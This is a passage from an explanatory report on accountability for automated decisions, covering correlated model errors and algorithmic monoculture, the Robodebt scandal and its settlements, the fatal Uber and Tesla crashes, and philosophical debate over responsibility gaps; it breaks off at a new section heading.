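Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. It should expect 5,000 errors whether a thousand clerks make the decisions or one computer does. What changes is how far the total may stray from 5,000. If n is the number of decisions, p the chance of error and ρ the correlation between any two errors, then

standard deviation = √(n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

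| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5,000 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,180 |
| 1 (one shared fault) | 5,000 | 21,800 |

If errors are independent, the total will almost always fall between 4,800 and 5,200. A single shared fault instead gives a 95 per cent chance of no errors and a 5 per cent chance of 100,000. The middle row is probably closer to a real office, where clerks learn from the same manual and the same manager. Even a correlation too slight to notice makes the total about thirty times more variable than if errors were independent.

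Scale therefore does not raise the expected number of errors. If each wrong decision did the same harm regardless of the others, an agency that cared only about the average total harm would have no reason to prefer the clerks. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. An appeals office that can handle 10,000 cases a year can deal with 5,000 mistakes but not 100,000. Robodebt generated so many enquiries that the department had to bring in many temporary staff.

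Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in five. The average applicant suffers two wrongful rejections either way. But among a million qualified applicants, the shared system would shut out 200,000, while ten independent employers would probably shut out nobody.

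### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers who buy from different vendors may still face this problem, because different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

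Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be common to all of them.

Some of this agreement may have a harmless explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and an error in the answer key would mark every model that gave the right answer wrong in the same way. The models are also old now. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that buying from different vendors guarantees independent judgement.

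Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would all have rejected the same 75 per cent. Some of the 20 per cent who got no interview were no doubt unsuitable, so that figure does not measure how many people were treated unjustly.

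The results changed when the researchers gave each firm a single job to fill. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, 30 people went without work whatever software the firms used. Those who were hired did better when all the firms shared a model, because a favoured applicant got many offers and could take the one she liked best. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Under a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

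Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use this point to defend shared algorithms more generally. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many people are. Once the first firm hires its top-ranked applicant, the second-ranked applicant is at the top of the list for the next firm. Human recruiters also make correlated errors, since they tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents.

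The argument depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if each firm takes everyone above a set score. In the calculation with ten employers, any qualified applicant who got through would be hired, so sharing a system reduced the number of people hired. The number of job vacancies at a given moment is closer to fixed, but a bank can refuse any number of borrowers and a welfare agency can bill any number of recipients. Robodebt had no quota of debts, so billing one person did not spare another.

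### Why each firm may still choose the shared system

A shared algorithm can also harm the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters or software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of software accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the software, although both would do better if they both used their own recruiters.

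The reason is that if both firms use the software, the second to hire gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be mistaken, whereas if it uses its own recruiters, it gets a fresh opinion on everyone who is left. In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the software does so 60 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that rankings further from the true order are less likely. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

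| | Other firm uses software | Other firm uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses software** | 6.18 | 6.38 |
| **This firm uses recruiters** | 6.14 | 6.21 |

Each firm gains by choosing the software, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 6.18 instead of 6.21.

The loss here is about half a per cent, and it would disappear if the software were somewhat more accurate. Later research suggests that such losses are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms do much better when they account for their rivals' use of the same ranking than when they simply follow it. Raghavan, who co-wrote the original warning, now agrees with Hedden that the danger is smaller than critics think.

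The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that if a system always picks whoever looks best on present evidence, its users may never find out that it has underrated someone. The bank in the first section likewise never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. When several systems work from separate records, one may pick a candidate whom the others pass over. In their simulations, decision-makers who pooled their records were more often wrong about which option was best than groups who learned separately. None of this research measured actual labour markets, so it is not known how much exclusion shared software causes there.

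### How a model's bias reaches new people

An error can also spread from a model to the people who use it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people to look briefly at groups of 12 faces and decide whether each group was on average happier or sadder. The groups were evenly balanced, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. When a picture is ambiguous, a network trained to minimise average loss does best by giving the more common answer, so a slight bias in the labels becomes a larger one in the output.

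New participants then did the same task, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. Over the experiment, the share of their own answers that were "sad" rose from about 50 to 56 per cent. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's changed their own much less often, and their bias did not grow significantly.

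Participants' judgements improved when Glickman and Sharot gave them an accurate network instead. Little depends on judging faces for half a second, and people may resist a machine more when they know the subject or the result will affect them. But if reviewers gradually adopt a model's bias, they stop being an independent check on it, and any labels they produce will pass the bias on to the next model.

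### The case for consistency

As defenders of Amsterdam's welfare model argued, an automated system should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 750,000 defendants in New York City whom judges had released or jailed before trial. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court. In simulations, using its predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut such failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

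Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back, so the researchers exploited differences between judges. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and let the model choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's rate. The results remain simulations, and real judges might have overruled the model. They do show that refusing to automate a decision has a cost, which falls on people whom judges jail needlessly. (The next section considers a similar argument about the crash rates of driverless cars.)

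Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the bail study, also argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that bias is easier to detect and correct in algorithms than in people. In an earlier experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of invented CVs and found that those with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies. The experiment took months and did not show them how to make any recruiter fairer. Mullainathan later helped expose the bias in Impact Pro, which took only an analysis of existing records, and changing the label then removed most of that bias. Hedden and Raghavan likewise think that discrimination is easier to detect when one ranking determines the outcome.

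Robodebt partly supports this. The fault was the same in every case, so outsiders could identify it within months of the national launch and explain it in a sentence. When the government gave in, it could find and refund everyone whose income it had averaged. It could never have done that if thousands of officers had each treated people unfairly in their own way.

The error was technically easy to correct, but officials, who could have stopped the averaging at any time, defended it for three years. Australian officials also misled the Ombudsman, whereas Impact Pro's manufacturer worked with the researchers on a remedy. Mullainathan's argument therefore holds where someone independent can test the system and the organisation that runs it has to act on the result. The Royal Commission proposed similar conditions: a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each automated process works,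 published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit the processes.

The bail study's argument also depends on an error rate measured in real use. A system that errs in 3 per cent of cases will on average do less harm than staff who err in 5 per cent, even if all its errors share a cause. The department had no such figure for Robodebt, because it launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating the trials. When nobody knows the error rate, or a mistake could shut someone out of every job or home on offer, there is a good case for keeping several independent decision-makers, or for starting with a few thousand cases. The thousand or so people in the last stage of Robodebt's limited release would have been enough to reveal the fault.

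### Who answered for Robodebt

Taxpayers have borne the cost. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and claimants received about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the resulting deal, worth $548.5 million. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. It includes $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. People who had not registered by 6 March received nothing from this settlement.

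The scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026), well above the $1.7 billion the original package was meant to save. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to exempt the new payments from tax and income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*; OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The firm that financed the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

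The Royal Commission questioned 115 witnesses, including former ministers, and concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison, who later became prime minister, and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the sealed findings quoted in NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Morrison had been warned that averaging was contrary to the legislation, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had been knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee.

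The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). After complaints, the inspector who oversees the NACC found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and recommended an investigation, which a deputy commissioner began in April 2025.

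On 11 March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it, which is a narrower question than whether they had run the scheme competently or lawfully.

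Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The NACC can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use key admissions from its inquiry in a criminal trial, and the NACC judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2026), who had raised the alarm about Robodebt in 2016, called the findings "a rare moment of accountability" but said many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

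In 2024, a separate disciplinary inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could penalise only those still in the public service, with measures such as reprimands, fines and demotions. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that former officials could also face a formal disciplinary declaration.

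## Automated driving deaths and the dispute over a responsibility gap

Nobody has been prosecuted over Robodebt. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged only the woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road while the car drove itself. Other people at Uber had decided how the car would recognise pedestrians, when it would brake and how many employees would supervise it.

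Some philosophers argue that machines that learn will increasingly cause harm that no one can fairly be blamed for. The Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida are useful tests of this idea because investigators and lawyers worked out in detail who had made which choice.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

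Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

To avoid a collision, the software had to predict where each object would go next. It first classified the object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that type of object and the object's recent positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. It predicted that pedestrians would cross only near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement, but only if it had consistently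 classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. An object's speed is

speed = (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are its positions at times t₁ and t₂, so a single position cannot reveal whether it is moving. After each change, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no history.

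| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
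| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg more than four seconds before its software treated her as an obstacle. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second because the company worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

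A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a)

to stop. When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 27 metres. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9, which gives 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Instead it hit her at 39 mph. The operator had taken the wheel 0.02 seconds earlier, and braked only after the impact.

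### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

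Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on. The conflict between the systems was real, but Uber could have solved it earlier.

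Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to account for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally saw jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking.

The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In-car video shows that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

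Vasquez's inattention was a serious failure, but a predictable one. Research in aviation and other industries has found that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer, a pattern known as automation complacency. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her task was in one way harder than reviewing a program's recommendations as a recruiter does, because most of the time she had nothing to decide.

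About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the footage. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, argued in a separate statement that the company had become complacent too, because it dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

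### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

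The board's findings explain the crash, but the board does not determine blame or liability. Federal law also bars using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident, so a victim's lawyers would have to prove Uber's mistakes from other evidence.

The county prosecutors in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so they sent the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The decision may have been legally correct, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime, but the public cannot assess it without her reasons.

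After Uber was cleared, the case returned to Phoenix. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, while Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers blamed Uber for leaving her alone in the car and said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

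Vasquez was at fault, and Uber's mistakes do not excuse her. But she had no say in Uber's decisions to delay braking, disable the Volvo's own safety system and remove the second operator from the car. Uber paid the family, suspended its tests for nine months and corrected many of the faults, including how its software treated jaywalkers. No court decided whether anyone at the company was to blame.

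### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury reached a different result in August 2025, in a case over a crash on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

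The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million and describes it as the first to find Autopilot defective. Of that sum, $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, and all of it fell on Tesla. The other $129 million was compensation, of which Tesla owed its share:

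0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" misled people because the system only assists the driver.

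Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted responsibility from the start. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time, and the three features were not standard. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a rear-end collision.

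The argument about McGee's foot is the strongest of these, because a safety system that overrides a driver who is pressing the accelerator creates dangers of its own. The same issue came up again in July 2026, when the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

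The argument about industry standards is weaker. General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and an assistance system that worked only on mapped motorways. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that makers of such systems develop better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. The Chamber objects that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others. But a car that steers itself invites automation complacency by giving its driver more opportunity to look away, so a manufacturer that adds self-steering has a reason to add safeguards against inattention.

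In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

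Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million punitive award. In its motion to the trial court, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times the compensation awarded against the company. A limit of three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total it owes to about $170 million. The punitive award would fall well within a limit of three times the full $129 million in compensation.

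Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not be punished at all when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The percentages of fault alone do not support that conclusion, because a company can contribute less to a crash than the driver and still have acted recklessly. The Foundation also denies that Tesla was reckless.

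### Did anyone lack knowledge and control?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have control over it. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully predict, so neither the maker nor the user meets these conditions. The machine cannot bear responsibility in their place. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

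The Tempe crash does not fit the second premise, because people at Uber, rather than a learning algorithm, set the rules that did the most damage. They decided that the software would discard an object's history when its classification changed, wait one second before braking and not expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. Nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact, but Uber expected errors of this kind in a system still under development, which is why it put an operator in the car. People can be to blame for a risk without foreseeing the exact accident, just as a driver who runs red lights is to blame without knowing whom they will hit.

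*Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar reply about companies in general. The organisation that uses an AI system usually decides its goals, its limits and how closely to monitor it, so it keeps a good deal of control. The article also borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between things we know we don't know and things we cannot yet imagine. Only the second kind of ignorance is much of an excuse. Uber knew that its software could misread a pedestrian, even though it did not know when this would happen.

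Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), object that Matthias's argument is too narrow. They distinguish four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | In the Tempe case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Vasquez was at fault, and there is a strong case against Uber |
| Moral accountability | People who understand and can explain their own part in what happened | Investigators could reconstruct the design choices |
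| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The NTSB gave one, but the prosecutor who cleared Uber did not |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm and are able to do it | Uber had no corporate safety plan and rarely checked on its operators |

They also argue that these gaps have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, and the Tempe crash supports this. Plenty of people could be blamed after Herzberg's death, but Uber had not given anyone enough responsibility for preventing it. Better methods of explaining what a neural network has learned would not have corrected that.

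Daniel Tigard rejects the conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He disputes the first premise, which makes responsibility depend on a single strict set of conditions. In ordinary life we hold people responsible in several ways, such as judging their character, demanding their reasons or imposing a penalty, and each has its own requirements. Someone who could not have predicted a harm may still owe an explanation. Tigard thinks some of these practices could extend to machines, for instance when we correct a system that has behaved badly. This reply risks making the gap disappear by changing what "responsible" means, since a family that wants to know who was to blame will not be satisfied to learn that engineers have corrected the software.

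Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), does not deny that responsibility gaps are possible. But he argues that their defenders have not made clear when they occur, which casts doubt on the second premise. He also questions the usually unstated assumption that a gap would be a serious problem. Perhaps society could compensate victims and give companies reasons to take care without finding anyone to blame.

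In *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022), John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but argues that some may be welcome. Some decisions require a person to sacrifice one important value for another, and that person may feel guilt or attract blame even after choosing as well as anyone could. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden. A driverless car that must hit one of two people may be an example. Nobody faced a tragic choice in the Tempe crash, because Uber could have kept the second operator and still tested its car.

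The Florida verdict's division of fault, 67 per cent to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, cannot show whether a responsibility gap existed, because shares of fault add up to 100 per cent however much of the accident was bad luck. The evidence about McGee's phone and Tesla's design choices is more relevant, and it suggests that each party had some knowledge and control.

Suppose instead that a company tests a driverless car thoroughly, monitors it closely and repairs every fault it finds. The car then misreads a combination of light and road markings that no engineer had thought of, and kills someone. It would be hard to blame anyone for that death, so this would be a real culpability gap. Matthias's argument may apply to a few such cases, but not to every crash that involves a learning machine.

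### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, that people will blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, much as part of a car's body crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, however, blaming the nearest person protects the technology and its makers.

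Vasquez's case fits the description well. She was the most visible person involved, had limited control over the system, and is the only one prosecutors charged. In another case, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what NHPR calls the first known felony case against someone using a partly automated system.

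The idea can be taken too far, because the nearest person may also deserve much of the blame. McGee chose to look for his phone while pressing the accelerator, and Vasquez chose to stream a television programme at work. A better test is whether each person's share of the blame matches the control they had. On that test, prosecuting Vasquez was defensible, but leaving Uber's decisions without any public judgement was not. The Florida jury avoided this problem by considering both the driver and the manufacturer.

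Companies can also create a crumple zone on purpose by giving a human a role in a process but little power over it. Workday's reliance on human review could have this effect, leaving employers to answer for decisions that Workday had largely shaped.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that ordinary people contribute to this pattern. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. But if both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

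In Tempe, both the software and the operator failed, so the experiment suggests that the public would have blamed the software too little. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not hold manufacturers to a high enough standard, and that national safety rules might work better. The Florida verdict only partly fits this prediction, because the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla but also imposed one of the largest penalties in any case about automated driving. The jurors heard weeks of evidence about the company's conduct, whereas the experiment's participants read short descriptions.

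*Distributing blame among multiple entities when autonomous technologies cause harm* (Ryan McManus, Catherine Mesick and Abraham Rutchick, 2025) compared ordinary cars with autonomous ones, and human soldiers with robots. Participants blamed the user of an autonomous car less than the driver of an ordinary one. As the human's involvement fell, they put more blame on the manufacturer and its executives. The moral crumple zone may therefore be mainly a problem of shared control, where a person in the driver's seat could still have acted.

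People often blame the machine itself as well. Many scholars regard this as scapegoating that lets its makers escape blame, since a machine cannot feel guilt or make amends. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but argue that people's complaints about them contain useful information about what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. Complaints that people do not understand how a system reached its decision suggest that its makers explained too little. Complaints that people could not overrule the system suggest that its design took away too much human authority. Complaints that the outcome is morally unacceptable call for a review of the standards behind the system as well as a technical repair.

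Their main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the hospital risk score Impact Pro. Families of deceased patients allege that a program called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90 per cent of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. If patients mostly complain that nobody could overrule the program, an investigator should find out whether those reviewers had the power to do so.

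This is a sensible place to begin an inquiry, but Killoran and Park wrote an opinion article and did not test whether the type of complaint predicts the type of fault. Complaints can also mislead. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", although the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and nothing blocked the view. The complaint by Vasquez's lawyer that Uber had left Vasquez alone in the car was a much better guide to what the company had done wrong.

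### Would a safer fleet change who must answer?

The best evidence suggests that the driverless taxis now carrying passengers crash less often than human drivers do. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest US operator, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They estimated that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

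These are large differences, but the comparison has limits. The researchers worked for Waymo. Its cars were well maintained and drove only in areas the company had chosen, while the human figures include old cars and drunk drivers. People also fail to report many minor crashes, so researchers must estimate the human crash rate. Waymo updates its software often, so earlier versions drove some of the miles studied. The results do not apply to systems such as Autopilot, which depend on a human driver.

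Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, the chance that it would cover m miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rate × m)

For 56.7 million miles this chance is about 51 per cent, so even a record with no deaths would prove little. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before the chance fell to 5 per cent. Waymo's data are therefore good evidence that its cars prevent injuries, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

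Suppose, however, that driverless cars would reduce a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 20. That would be a strong reason to allow them, just as the New York bail study was a reason to consider using a model. But it would not determine who should answer for the remaining 20 deaths. Suppose no reasonable precaution would have prevented 15 of them, but a fault caused the other five, and the company had found it months earlier and postponed the repair to save money. Saving 80 lives would not excuse the company for those five deaths, any more than saving hundreds of patients would excuse a surgeon for operating drunk.

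The 15 other deaths come closer to a true culpability gap. The victims' families would still need money and an explanation, and the company is in the best position to provide both. Strict liability, discussed in the next section, can make the company pay even in these cases.

The Chamber of Commerce warns that heavy liability works as a tax on innovation. This is partly right, because thousands of drivers and their insurers used to share the cost of the city's 100 deaths, whereas one company would bear the cost of the 20. That company might stay out of the market even though its cars would save lives. But if compensation per death stayed the same, the total would fall by four-fifths, and the company could recover it through fares. The objection is stronger against punitive damages, which can far exceed the harm and are hard to predict.

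A company that is responsible for its whole fleet also has a reason to correct a fault in every vehicle at once. In April 2025 a driverless taxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, misjudged an approaching car in Las Vegas and hit it at 43 mph. The company suspended its service and recalled the software on 270 vehicles a month later, according to Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school.

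## New liability law in the European Union and the United States

Someone harmed by software usually cannot get compensation just by showing that the software made a mistake. In a negligence claim, they must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under strict product liability, they do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. From December 9, 2026, a new EU law extends strict liability to software and makes defects and causation easier to prove. California and Connecticut have taken a smaller step by barring some defendants from blaming the software.

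### Why a claim about AI is hard to prove

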